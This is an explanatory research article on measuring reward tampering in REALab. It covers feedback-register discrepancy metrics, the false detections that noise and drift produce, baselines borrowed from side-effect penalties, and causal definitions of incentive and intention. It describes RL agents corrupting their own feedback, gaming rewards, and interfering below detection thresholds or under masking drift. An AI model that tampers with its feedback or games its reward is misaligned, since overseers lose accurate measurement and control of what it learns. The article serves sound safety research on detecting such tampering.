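# False signals in feedback-register discrepancy metrics for reward tampering

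## What a feedback register is and how the discrepancy metric works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the *agent*, by trial and error. At each step $t$, the agent observes the state of its environment, $S_t$, and picks an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. The *return* is the total reward it collects over an *episode*, one complete run such as a single game of chess. Training changes the policy in whatever way raises the expected return.

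The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In an MDP, the learning algorithm receives the reward exactly as the reward function produced it. Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the reward computation defines the agent's task, so it "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This assumption is sensible for chess but less safe for a system that learns from people. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant might learn to be useful, but it might also learn behaviour that gradually turns the user into someone who gives high ratings.

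Influencing the user in that way is an example of *tampering*, in which an agent corrupts its own feedback. To study tampering in the laboratory, researchers need simulated environments where feedback can be corrupted before it reaches the learner, and a way to measure when this has happened. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a platform from DeepMind, provides both.

Feedback in REALab passes through a *register*, a part of the environment that stores a feedback value and that the agent's actions can disturb. The *written value* is the number that goes into the register, and the *read value* is the number that comes out and reaches the learning algorithm. (The original papers call these "true feedback" and "observed feedback".) The *discrepancy* is the read value minus the written value. It measures what happened to the register, but researchers mostly want to know about the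 *tampering incentive*, which is whether the learning algorithm reinforces behaviour because that behaviour corrupts feedback. The discrepancy can be large when the agent has nothing to gain, and it can be zero even though the agent has interfered with its feedback.

### The corrupt feedback MDP

REALab's formal model is the corrupt feedback MDP. It extends an ordinary MDP with a general notion of feedback, which includes reward, and a function that can alter the feedback before the agent receives it.

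1. The agent observes $S_t$ and chooses both an action $A_t$ and a *query* $K_t$. The query is a request for feedback about something, typically "how good would this action be?"
2. The *feedback function* $\delta$ answers the query and produces the written value:
$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$$
3. The environment moves on, under a transition function $f$ that may involve chance:
$$S_{t+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid S_t, A_t)$$
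4. The *corruption function* $c$ turns the written value into the read value:
$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where the agent always queries the action it is taking ($K_t = A_t$), the feedback function is the reward function $r$, and $c$ outputs $D_{t+1}$ unchanged. The model includes $r$ separately even when the feedback is something else, such as a supervisor's approval. Researchers use the *true return*, the total of $r$ over an episode, to evaluate how well the agent did the job, whatever feedback it learned from.

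The corruption function takes $S_{t+1}$, the state *after* the action, so an action can corrupt the feedback on itself. For example, an agent that kicks the register at step $t$ can receive positive feedback for the kick.

The formula for $c$ also doesn't include what caused the corruption, which is the source of most of the difficulties with the metric. Corruption depends on the state of the world, and the agent's action matters only through its effect on that state. If the register ends up in the wrong position, $c$ returns the same read value whether the agent pushed it there on purpose, tripped over it, or was across the room when jitter in the physics simulation moved it.

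The learner's history consists of states, queries, actions and read values, but never the written values. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves how much true reward an agent can lose as a result. It uses a forerunner of the model in which each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines what the agent sees instead. Any such environment has a mirror image, built by replacing every true reward $x$ with $1-x$ and changing the corruption function so that the agent observes the same rewards as before. The agent therefore behaves identically in both environments, and its true rewards in the two add up to exactly 1 per step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. An agent's *regret* is its shortfall in true reward against the best policy for that environment. If the designers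 cannot rule out any corruption function in advance, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. From the read values alone, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. To measure the discrepancy, an experimenter therefore has to keep a log of the written values, which is easy in a simulator but much harder when the written value is a person's honest opinion.

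### Two blocks on the floor

REALab's registers are physical blocks in a three-dimensional world. The agent controls an avatar with a first-person view, and its task is to collect apples before time runs out. It can also push, carry or throw the blocks that hold its feedback.

Uesato and colleagues encoded the stored value as the distance between two blocks, a *base block* and an *offset block*. Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the base block corrupts every reading from then on. This difference makes sense if each write repositions the offset block relative to the base block's original position but never moves the base block back.

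An example with made-up numbers shows the difference. The blocks sit on a line, where one unit of distance stands for one unit of feedback. The base block starts at position 0, and writing a value $v$ puts the offset block at position $v$. At step 2, between the write and the read, an accident moves either the offset block from 0 to 12 or the base block from 0 to −4.

| Step | Written value | Read value, offset block knocked to 12 | Read value, base block shoved to −4 |
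|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With the offset block, the discrepancy is 12 at step 2, then drops to zero because the write at step 3 repositions the block. With the base block, the discrepancy is 4 from step 2 until the episode ends.

### Three forms of the metric

A *discrepancy metric* is any summary of these differences that researchers use to measure tampering. The simplest form is the per-step discrepancy itself:

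$$\Delta_t = \tilde{D}_t - D_t$$

It keeps the sign and the timing, so it is the best form for working out what happened in a particular episode, but it is clumsy for comparing agents over thousands of episodes.

Adding up the sizes of the discrepancies gives an episode total:

$$T = \sum_t |\Delta_t|$$

One could also drop the absolute value. The signed sum is the total feedback read minus the total feedback written, so it measures how much the register overstated the agent's feedback over the whole episode. But positive and negative discrepancies cancel, so an episode with one discrepancy of +12 and another of −12 has a signed sum of zero, the same as an episode in which nobody went near the blocks.

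The remaining form is the share of episodes in which a discrepancy exceeds some threshold $\theta$ at any step. Over $N$ episodes,

$$P_\theta = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \max_t |\Delta^{(i)}_t| > \theta\,\}$$

where $\Delta^{(i)}_t$ is the discrepancy at step $t$ of episode $i$ and # counts the episodes that qualify. This is the form that Uesato and colleagues reported, with $\theta = 10$ and averages over 5,000 episodes of each trained agent. (They wrote that an episode counts if the difference "exceeds" the threshold, which leaves open whether a large negative difference counts as well. The absolute value in the formula counts it.) Some threshold is necessary because noise in the physics simulation produces small differences even when the agent leaves the register alone. In their main task a small apple is worth 1 and a large apple 10, so an episode counts as tampering only if at least one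 reading is off by more than a large apple.

The forms can disagree badly. Suppose the two accidents in the table happen in episodes of 50 steps. The knocked offset block gives an episode total of 12, and the episode counts as tampering under the threshold. The shoved base block gives 49 readings that are each off by 4, for a total of 196. That is about sixteen times as large, but the episode does not count as tampering.

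The threshold is also measured in units of feedback, and different agents receive different feedback. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, the standard agent's written values were rewards of the kind just described. For the agents that learned from approval, the written value was a score for the queried action minus the average score over all actions. A threshold of 10 may therefore be stricter for one kind of agent than for the other.

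### Tampering and gaming

The discrepancy can be zero even when the feedback is bad. Everitt and colleagues (2017) describe an agent in a boat racing game that learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. The scoring rule did award those points, so if the game had sent its score through a register, the written and read values would have matched at every step.

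This is *reward gaming*, in which the agent leaves the feedback channel alone and exploits a written value that misstates the goal. In tampering, the feedback function may be correct, but an error arises after the value is written and before it is read. The boat therefore needs a better reward function, while the register needs a better-protected channel. The discrepancy metric applies only to tampering.

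The 2017 model and *REALab* define "true" differently. In the 2017 model, the true reward is what the designers intended, so the boat in the lagoon has a high observed reward, a true reward near zero, and a large gap between them, called corruption. In *REALab* (2020), "true feedback" is whatever the feedback function produced, sensible or not, so the same boat has no gap. A result about "corruption" in one paper may therefore not apply to the other.

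Much like REALab, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explicitly excludes gaming from reward tampering, which it defines as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. But its reward process includes more than a register. It also includes the information that the reward function receives about the world, and the paper treats interference with that information as a separate form of tampering. If an agent covers the camera through which its supervisor watches, and the misled supervisor writes a value that is too high, the register delivers that value unchanged. The discrepancy is zero even though the agent has tampered. Kumar and colleagues also discuss corruption of the feedback provider's inputs, but subtracting one register value from another will not detect it, because the corruption happens before the value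 is written.

More recent work mostly keeps the distinction but treats the boundary as less certain. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists reward tampering and specification gaming (satisfying the specification literally but not as intended) as separate categories of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into flawed reward signals and under-constrained environments, and describes the boundary as "necessarily fuzzy". A register is hard to classify because it is both part of the reward machinery and a pair of unprotected blocks on the floor, so throwing one of the blocks arguably belongs in both categories.

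In Kumar, Uesato and colleagues' model, the agent receives a stream of values read from the register, not a reward function. Which function those values follow depends partly on what the agent does to the register. This helps explain their response to an old objection, that an agent that tampers has simply maximised the reward function it was given. In a forum post introducing the two 2020 papers, they wrote that this typically assumes the wrong framing.

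### What the authors warn about

Kumar and colleagues' main caveat is that a discrepancy does not separate active tampering from a failure to preserve the register. One agent might throw a block across the room because throwing it has earned reward before, while another might bump the same block on its way to an apple. Both leave the block in the wrong place and get the same $\Delta_t$. Accidental bumps are plausible, since Uesato and colleagues noticed that random actions can frequently leave a constant error in the register for an entire episode, as one would expect from an early bump to the base block.

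They advise reading corruption together with task performance, and comparing both against a *baseline agent* that has no incentive to tamper. If an agent corrupts its feedback far more often than the baseline and also earns a much lower true return, it is probably moving blocks instead of collecting apples. If it matches the baseline on both counts, its discrepancies probably come from bumping into loose objects as it moves around the room. The agent that Uesato and colleagues trained on rewards delivered directly, without a register, makes a natural baseline because it gains nothing by moving the blocks. It still crossed the threshold in 6% of episodes in the main task, so a 6% rate in another agent would not by itself be evidence of tampering.

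The comparison uses averages, so it can support the claim that an agent design tampers more than the baseline does, but it cannot show whether the agent in a particular episode was tampering or being clumsy.

Kumar and colleagues also describe REALab as a valid but incomplete unit test, borrowing the programmers' term for a small check on one component. The test is incomplete because a design can leave these particular blocks alone and still tamper with some other channel. False signals threaten its validity, because a failed test is informative only if a large discrepancy indicates a tampering incentive. There are three well-understood ways a large discrepancy can arise without one.

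Random or drifting dynamics can change the stored value when the agent has done nothing, and the difference still counts against the agent. Feedback is irrelevant if corrupting it doesn't change the learned behaviour. For example, a register might add the same constant to every score the algorithm compares, which can produce a large discrepancy even though the agent has no incentive to tamper. When rewards are delayed, the learner reads a value some steps after it enters the register. Subtracting values that belong to different steps can then create a discrepancy in an untouched register or cancel one that the agent caused.

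## Theory of noise and drift, and what to compare the agent with

A register can go wrong with nobody near it. Its blocks jitter a little at every step of the physics simulation, and over a long episode they may creep across the floor. To see how much of a discrepancy is the agent's doing, one can split it up:

$$\Delta_t = \varepsilon_t + b_t + g_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is random error, which averages zero. The *drift* $b_t$ is error that builds up over time without the agent. The agent's effect, $g_t$, is the discrepancy that occurred minus the one that would have occurred if the agent had left the register alone. We can add these terms for the two-block register because they are all distances along the same line.

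An experimenter with a log of written and read values knows $\Delta_t$ but none of its parts. Even knowing $g_t$ would not show whether the agent has a tampering incentive. Training algorithms make agents try random actions to discover what works, and *REALab* lists this exploration among the ways an agent design without a tampering incentive can still corrupt its feedback. A random shove that hits a block counts toward $g_t$, even though the agent did not learn it from reward.

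### How random error becomes a detection

Suppose there is no drift, the agent never touches the register, and the error at each step is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that a single reading crosses the threshold $\theta$ is

$$p = 2\,[1 - \Phi(\theta/\sigma)]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An episode of $T$ steps gives the error $T$ chances to cross, so the share of episodes that count as tampering is

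$$P = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

The table uses 1,000-step episodes and takes its threshold of 10 from the experiments of Uesato and colleagues. The error sizes are invented for illustration.

| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that one reading crosses | Share of episodes that count as tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻²³ | 0% |
| 2 | 0.00006% | 0.06% |
| 2.5 | 0.006% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 58% |
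| 4 | 1.2% | over 99.9% |

Every episode in the last column is a *spurious detection*, meaning that the metric indicates tampering although the agent has no incentive to tamper. The rate rises about a thousandfold, from 0.06% to 58%, when the standard deviation increases from 2 to 3. If only readings that are too high count, these rates become 0.03% and 35%. A standard deviation of 2.5 would by itself reproduce the 6% rate of the agent trained without a register, but Uesato and colleagues describe the noise in their simulator as small, so bumps are the more likely cause of that agent's rate.

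The rate also depends on episode length. With a standard deviation of 3, an episode of 300 steps has a 23% chance of a spurious detection, against 58% for 1,000 steps. In the main task of Uesato and colleagues, collecting the large apple ends the episode, so an agent that does the task well produces fewer readings than one that ignores the apples until time runs out. The second agent would therefore score higher for tampering even if neither touched a block.

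The 58% figure depends heavily on the errors being independent from step to step. If a single random error lasts for the whole episode, there is one chance to cross the threshold instead of 1,000, and the figure falls to 0.09%. In a two-block register, the effect of noise depends on which block jitters. The offset block's errors are close to independent because each write resets it, while the base block's errors add up to a random walk. If the base block moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 per step, the accumulated error after 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 9.5. A little over half of all episodes then cross the threshold at some point, nearly as many as with independent errors ten times the size.

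If the base block drifts steadily by 0.02 a step, the discrepancy reaches 10 after 500 steps and crosses the threshold on the next one, even if the agent does nothing. The metric then counts every 1,000-step episode as tampering but no 400-step episode.

Drift and random error cause more false detections together than either does alone. A drift of 0.005 a step adds up to 5 over 1,000 steps, which never crosses the threshold by itself. Random error that is independent at each step, with a standard deviation of 2, almost never crosses it either. With both present, about 55% of episodes count as tampering, because late in the episode the drift has covered about half the distance to the threshold and the error only has to cover the rest. An experimenter therefore cannot correct the total detection rate by measuring the false-detection rates from drift and random error separately and subtracting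 both.

### Interference below the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces spurious detections, but an agent can still interfere by amounts too small to cross any given threshold. When the standard deviation is 3, the threshold must be a little over 13 to limit spurious detections to 1% of 1,000-step episodes.

Suppose an agent shoves the base block by 5 on its first step, in a room where the random error has a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 steps it reads 5,000 units of feedback that nobody wrote, equivalent to 500 large apples. The metric with a threshold of 10 counts only 0.03% of such episodes, but it counts nearly every episode in which an agent knocks the offset block once by 15 and gains 15 units.

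Drift can also conceal interference completely. Let the base block drift so that readings fall by 0.02 a step. An agent that leaves the register alone ends up with a discrepancy below −10, and all its episodes count as tampering if the metric uses absolute values. Another agent shoves the block by +10 at the start. Its discrepancy begins near 10, slides down through zero and ends at −10 without ever exceeding the threshold. That agent has raised its own feedback by a large apple's worth at every step, and its measured tampering rate is 0%, against 100% for the agent that did nothing. (These numbers, too, are only illustrations.)

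### What would the register look like without the agent?

Taking drift out of the measurement requires a *baseline*: some account of the state the register would have been in without the interference. Research on *side effects*, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal, ran into the same problem earlier. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave agents a reward with a penalty for changing the world:

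$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

The penalty is the distance $d$ between the actual state and a baseline state $s'$, scaled by $\beta$. The paper compares several baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square.

The simplest baseline is the *starting-state baseline*, the world as it was when the agent began. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi changes the world irreversibly, so the agent is penalized for a change it didn't cause. With two of the three distance measures in the experiment, the agent learned to take the dish off the belt.

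The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the penalty disappears. But in another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt before it falls off the end. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

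The *stepwise inaction baseline* replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing. Each action is penalized once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the states are compared. By the time it breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, so the agent receives no penalty. An *inaction rollout* fixes this by simulating, from both the actual state and the baseline state, what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The vase breaks in the first simulation and survives in the second, and the penalty is based on that difference.

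Applying Krakovna and colleagues' baselines to a register is an extrapolation, because their work was not about registers. In their work, the baseline is part of the reward, so the agent learns bad behaviour from a fault in it, whereas in a tampering measurement the same fault leads evaluators to assign blame wrongly.

Let $e(s)$ be the register's error in state $s$. An analogue of their rollout penalty for the action at step $t-1$ is

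$$G_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \bigl|\,e(s_{t+k}) - e(s'_{t+k})\,\bigr|$$

where $s_{t+k}$ and $s'_{t+k}$ are the states $k$ steps into the two rollouts, and the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later differences less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, shoving the base block by 3 gives $G_t = 3$, because the error persists through the whole rollout. Knocking the offset block by 3 gives 0.03, because the next write corrects it. The formula therefore captures the difference between lasting and momentary corruption.

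The table shows how much error each baseline attributes to the agent when the register's base block drifts by 0.02 a step, which adds up to 12 by step 600. The first two columns give the error from a comparison at step 600, and the last two give totals over the episode.

| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction | Stepwise with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never touches the register | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
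| Shoves the base block by 3 at step 100 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knocks away a support, so that the base block slides by 3 ten steps later | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Shoves the base block by 3 at step 100 and back at step 200 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Pushes the drifted base block back to its original position at step 600 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The ordinary discrepancy metric reports the values in the starting-state column. It uses a starting-state baseline because writes refer to the base block's original position, so it has the same flaw as in the sushi restaurant example and attributes everything that happens in the room to the agent. It also fails to flag the agent in the last row, which moved its own feedback by 12.

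The fourth row shows offsetting. Between steps 100 and 200 the agent read feedback that was too high, but a comparison with inaction at step 600 misses this. A comparison at every step would catch it. The stepwise baselines also catch it, but they count the repair as a second offence, which isn't always fair. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that offsetting is sometimes desirable, as when an agent opens the front door to go shopping and closes it again so that the wind doesn't knock anything over. An agent that bumps a block on its way to an apple and then puts it back seems similar.

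Rollouts look like the best of these options, but they need a simulator that can replay the same moment twice. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. The two rollouts also need the same random draws. If each has its own independent error with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.8, and the chance of at least one spurious detection in 1,000 steps rises to about 33%, compared with 0.06% when no baseline is subtracted.

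Matching the draws may not be enough. Lindner and colleagues note that many environments are chaotic, so any action leads to a very different state than inaction would. In a room full of loose objects, an agent that steps left instead of standing still might set off a chain of collisions that ends at the register. Comparing the rollouts would correctly trace the resulting error to the agent's step, but that would be weak evidence of tampering.

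Real rollouts also have to end at some point. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such proposals, warns that a finite window misses later effects and brings back offsetting within the window. Finally, doing nothing can cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. An agent compared with that baseline isn't penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. In much the same way, an agent isn't penalized for pushing a register block off a ledge early if the block was about to slide off anyway.

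### A baseline agent that keeps its distance

The baseline agent that *REALab* recommends requires less from the simulator. Drift and jitter affect it and the agent under test equally, but accidents do so only if both agents are equally likely to have them.

Suppose that any agent walking past the blocks has a 10% chance of bumping them. The baseline agent's route takes it past them in one episode out of ten, so it corrupts its feedback in 1% of episodes. The other agent has learned to collect apples at the far end of the room and passes the blocks in eight episodes out of ten, so its rate is 8%. Neither agent is trying to move the blocks, but the difference looks like an eightfold increase in tampering. The problem is worst when the baseline is an agent that stands still, because it never bumps the blocks and so every accident by the other agent looks like tampering.

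An agent's route can affect whether it tampers. Uesato and colleagues observed that agents trained on approval scores for their own actions tampered if and only if they met a register on their way to the apples. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between registers and apples in several experiments, because when the register blocks were too far away, the agents did not explore enough to discover that they could move them. An agent design with a tampering incentive can therefore pass the test because of where the registers are placed.

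A comparison agent can also interfere too often. If it acts at random, it may bump the blocks constantly, which can make an agent that moves them for the reward look careful. Task performance helps to expose such a case. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained agents on a reward for satisfying simulated needs, then retrained them with an extra action that reset those needs for free. Average success during training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Metoyer judged that agents had adopted the exploit if they pressed the reset more than once per episode late in training and succeeded clearly less often than agents trained on the task reward alone. The second condition does not depend on how often another agent presses the reset.

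It seems better to keep the room, the task and the positions of the blocks the same, and to let the agents' routes differ as a result of what they learned. An agent with a tampering incentive goes to the blocks because moving them earns it reward. Matching it with a baseline agent that happens to spend as long near the register would therefore remove part of the effect being measured.

### Causing a discrepancy and aiming at it

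Even a perfect estimate of $g_t$ measures only what the agent caused, not whether it acted to get the reward. Philosophers and lawyers have long distinguished what people cause from what they intend, and some *REALab* researchers have worked on formal versions of this distinction.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams*. These are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decision and its *utility*, the quantity it maximises. For a standard agent with a register, the decision is the choice of policy and the utility is the total of the read values. One path runs from the policy through the apples and then the written values to the read values. Another runs from the policy to the position of the blocks, and then directly to the read values.

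An *instrumental control incentive* exists on a variable $X$, such as the position of a block, if the agent's influence on $X$ makes a difference to its utility. Formally, the expected difference below must not be zero under any optimal policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,U(X_d) - U \,\big|\, o\,\bigr] \neq 0$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes before deciding, and $U$ is its actual utility. $U(X_d)$ is the utility in a hypothetical world where the agent acts as it did, but $X$ takes the value it would have had under another decision $d$. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Bolting the blocks to the floor removes the part of the path from the decision to $X$, and training the agent on something other than the read values removes the part from $X$ to the utility.

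The definition excludes pure side effects. If training no longer uses the register, but the blocks are still on the floor and the best route to the apples runs through them, every optimal agent causes a discrepancy but none has a control incentive. But the inequality also holds when the influence lowers utility. If the best route knocks a block in a direction that lowers the agent's utility by 3 units, but leads to an apple worth 10, there is a control incentive on the block. The earlier paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues uses an informal definition that excludes this case: the agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward.

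Neither version settles whether the agent acted for the sake of the corruption. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this. An agent intended an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it also produced that outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, so he intended to get it. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

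This example applies the test to a register, using invented numbers. An agent can enter the left or right room. The doorway on the right is narrow, and anyone who squeezes through it pushes the base block and adds 3 to the total feedback.

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Apples in the left room | 4 | 2 |
| Apple in the right room | 10 | 1 |
| Total read value for going right (apple plus shove) | 13 | 4 |
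| Total for going left, if the extra 3 comes anyway | 7 | 5 |

In both games the agent goes right, and the discrepancy is 3. Both games also have a control incentive on the block. If the block were put back where it would have stood had the agent gone left, the total would drop from 13 to 10 in Game A and from 4 to 1 in Game B. If the agent were instead guaranteed the extra 3 in either room, it would still go right in Game A, to get the large apple. In Game B it would go left, so the shove was the reason it went right.

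People often act for several reasons, none sufficient alone, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. In Game A, guaranteeing the large apple is enough, since going left would then yield 14. The shove is not in that set, so the agent did not intend it.

The definition also handles drift that the agent cannot affect. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy, and such drift is one of these outcomes. They argue that an earlier definition, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), gets similar cases wrong. Their example is a recommendation algorithm whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which adds to the watch time. Under the earlier definition,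 the algorithm intends this extra watch time, although it cannot make the user fall asleep. A register that jams at a high value by itself would be a comparable case.

### What one has to know about the agent

Checking for a control incentive requires knowing the causal structure of the environment and the agent's objective. In a simulator, the structure is usually available because the designers specified it, but the objective is less certain. Uesato and colleagues trained two versions of one algorithm on the same feedback function, one with and one without a correction for how often the agent asked about each action, and the versions converged to different behaviour. Knowing the reward is therefore not enough to determine what a learning algorithm optimises.

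The diagrams have limits even when both are known. An arrow means only that one variable *can* affect another, so the 2019 paper on tampering warns that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never show that one exists. The 2021 paper adds that its results do not measure how strong an incentive is, and that diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. A block that drifts into the agent's reach halfway through an episode would therefore be hard to represent. The definition also concerns optimal policies, and trained agents may be far from optimal.

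Intention requires much more, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition needs the agent's utility function and the probabilities it assigns to different causal models of the world. The main definition of Ward and colleagues also depends on the agent's own model. Nobody can simply read these off a trained neural network. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) represents an AI system's beliefs as a causal influence diagram, but acknowledges that there is no universally accepted theory of belief and that attributing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial. Inferring beliefs from behaviour is easier with a dog that is eyeing unattended food, because people have a fair idea of what a dog wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it is much less clear which drives, if any, to assume for language models.

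For this reason Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that needs no access to the agent's beliefs or goals. The experimenter fixes the outcome in the actual environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this definition agrees with the main one if the agent is *robustly optimal* (it picks the best policy under every possible intervention), departs from its alternative only for a strict gain, and shares a causal model with the experimenter. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives theoretical bounds on how well one can predict an agent's choices in new environments from its behaviour, even assuming that a well-specified causal model underlies that behaviour.

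When the assumptions fail, the results become ambiguous. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. The paper gives two other explanations, and the behaviour alone does not show which of the three is correct. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the new sentence named the explosive, or that sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

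The paper's most relevant case for register experiments is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained on such levels kept running to the end even when researchers placed the coin directly in front of them, so by this test they had not intended to get the coin. An agent that has learned to throw blocks might behave similarly. If researchers guaranteed it the extra feedback, it might keep throwing blocks because its policy is now fixed. The test would then indicate that the agent did not intend the corruption, even though corrupted feedback taught it to throw.

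The incentive to tamper comes from the learning algorithm, not the finished policy, so the intervention should come before training. One could train two agents in identical rooms and break the link between the blocks and the read values for only one of them. The agent trained on directly delivered rewards provides such a comparison, but it learns from clean feedback. The agent that gets its feedback from the blocks also has to cope with jitter and drift, and may be clumsier simply because it learned less well. A closer match would be an agent that reads its feedback from a second register, out of its reach, that jitters and drifts like the first. Moving the blocks on the floor would then not affect its feedback. If the agent with the link intact still moved its blocks far more often, noisy feedback alone could not explain the difference.

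## Theory of register errors that leave learning unchanged

A learning algorithm chooses between actions by comparing their feedback. An equal error on every action can therefore leave its choice unchanged, however large the error is, while a much smaller error on a single action can change it.

Suppose an agent has two actions, a good one with a written value of 1 and a bad one with a written value of 0.

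| | Reading after good action | Reading after bad action | Largest discrepancy | Action the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 0 | 0 | good |
| +50 on both actions | 51 | 50 | 50 | good |
| +1.5 on the bad action only | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | bad |

With a threshold of 10, the metric counts every episode in the second row as tampering and none in the third, even though the error in the third row changes what the agent learns and the error in the second does not.

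The preference reverses when the error on the bad action exceeds the error on the good one by more than 1, the gap between the written values. Limiting the size of errors therefore guarantees the right preference only if the limit is below half the gap, here 0.5. Everitt and colleagues considered such a limit in their 2017 paper, but all of their examples violate it because a corrupt state can have a high observed reward and a true reward near zero.

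This gives a formal version of irrelevant feedback. Let $\bar e(s,a)$ be the average error in the reading after action $a$ in state $s$. For a learner that looks only one step ahead, the error is irrelevant if $\bar e(s,a)$ is the same for every action. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An error of 0.9 on the bad action alone would also do no harm.)

The same mismatch between size and effect exists for whole reward functions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) discusses the $L_2$ distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. A reward function multiplied by a million is very far from the original by this measure, but both rank all policies in the same order. A tiny reward function is very close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

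### Corruption that ignores the query

Uesato and colleagues base their theory on *additive query-independent corruption*:

$$c(s,k,d) = d + c_s$$

The register adds a fixed offset $c_s$ to the written value $d$. The offset depends only on the state $s$ after the action, not on which action the query $k$ was about. For example, an agent might be able to press a button that increases its feedback score.

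Shoving the base block by 4 fits this definition because it offsets every later reading by 4. Carrying the offset block to a particular spot doesn't fit, because the reading then depends only on that spot, and the written value is lost. No algorithm can learn from feedback that the register always overwrites with a constant, so some restriction on the corruption is necessary.

The restriction doesn't help an ordinary learner, which always queries the action it takes. Uesato and colleagues show this for learning from approval, a supervisor's score that already reflects an action's long-term consequences, so that the learner only has to look one step ahead. The best policy for such a learner is

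$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \bigl\{\, \delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[\,c_{S'} \mid s,a\,] \,\bigr\}$$

where $S'$ is the next state. The learner treats the corruption as part of the reward. The offset doesn't depend on the query, but it depends on the next state, which depends on the action.

Their appendix shows how large the offset must be to mislead the learner. Suppose one state has an offset of $L$, all others have none, and the bad action's probability of leading to that state is $D$ higher than the good action's. The learner then prefers the bad action if $L$ exceeds the gap in approval divided by $D$. With a gap of 1, an offset just above 1 is enough if the bad action always leads to that state and the good action never does. If the bad action is only 10 percentage points more likely to lead there, the offset must exceed 10.

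### Why the corruption cancels

*Decoupled approval*, the method that Uesato and colleagues propose, draws the action and the query independently from the same policy. The agent carries out the action but learns only from the score for the query. In the policy-gradient version, the policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and each step changes them by

$$\alpha\,\tilde d\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

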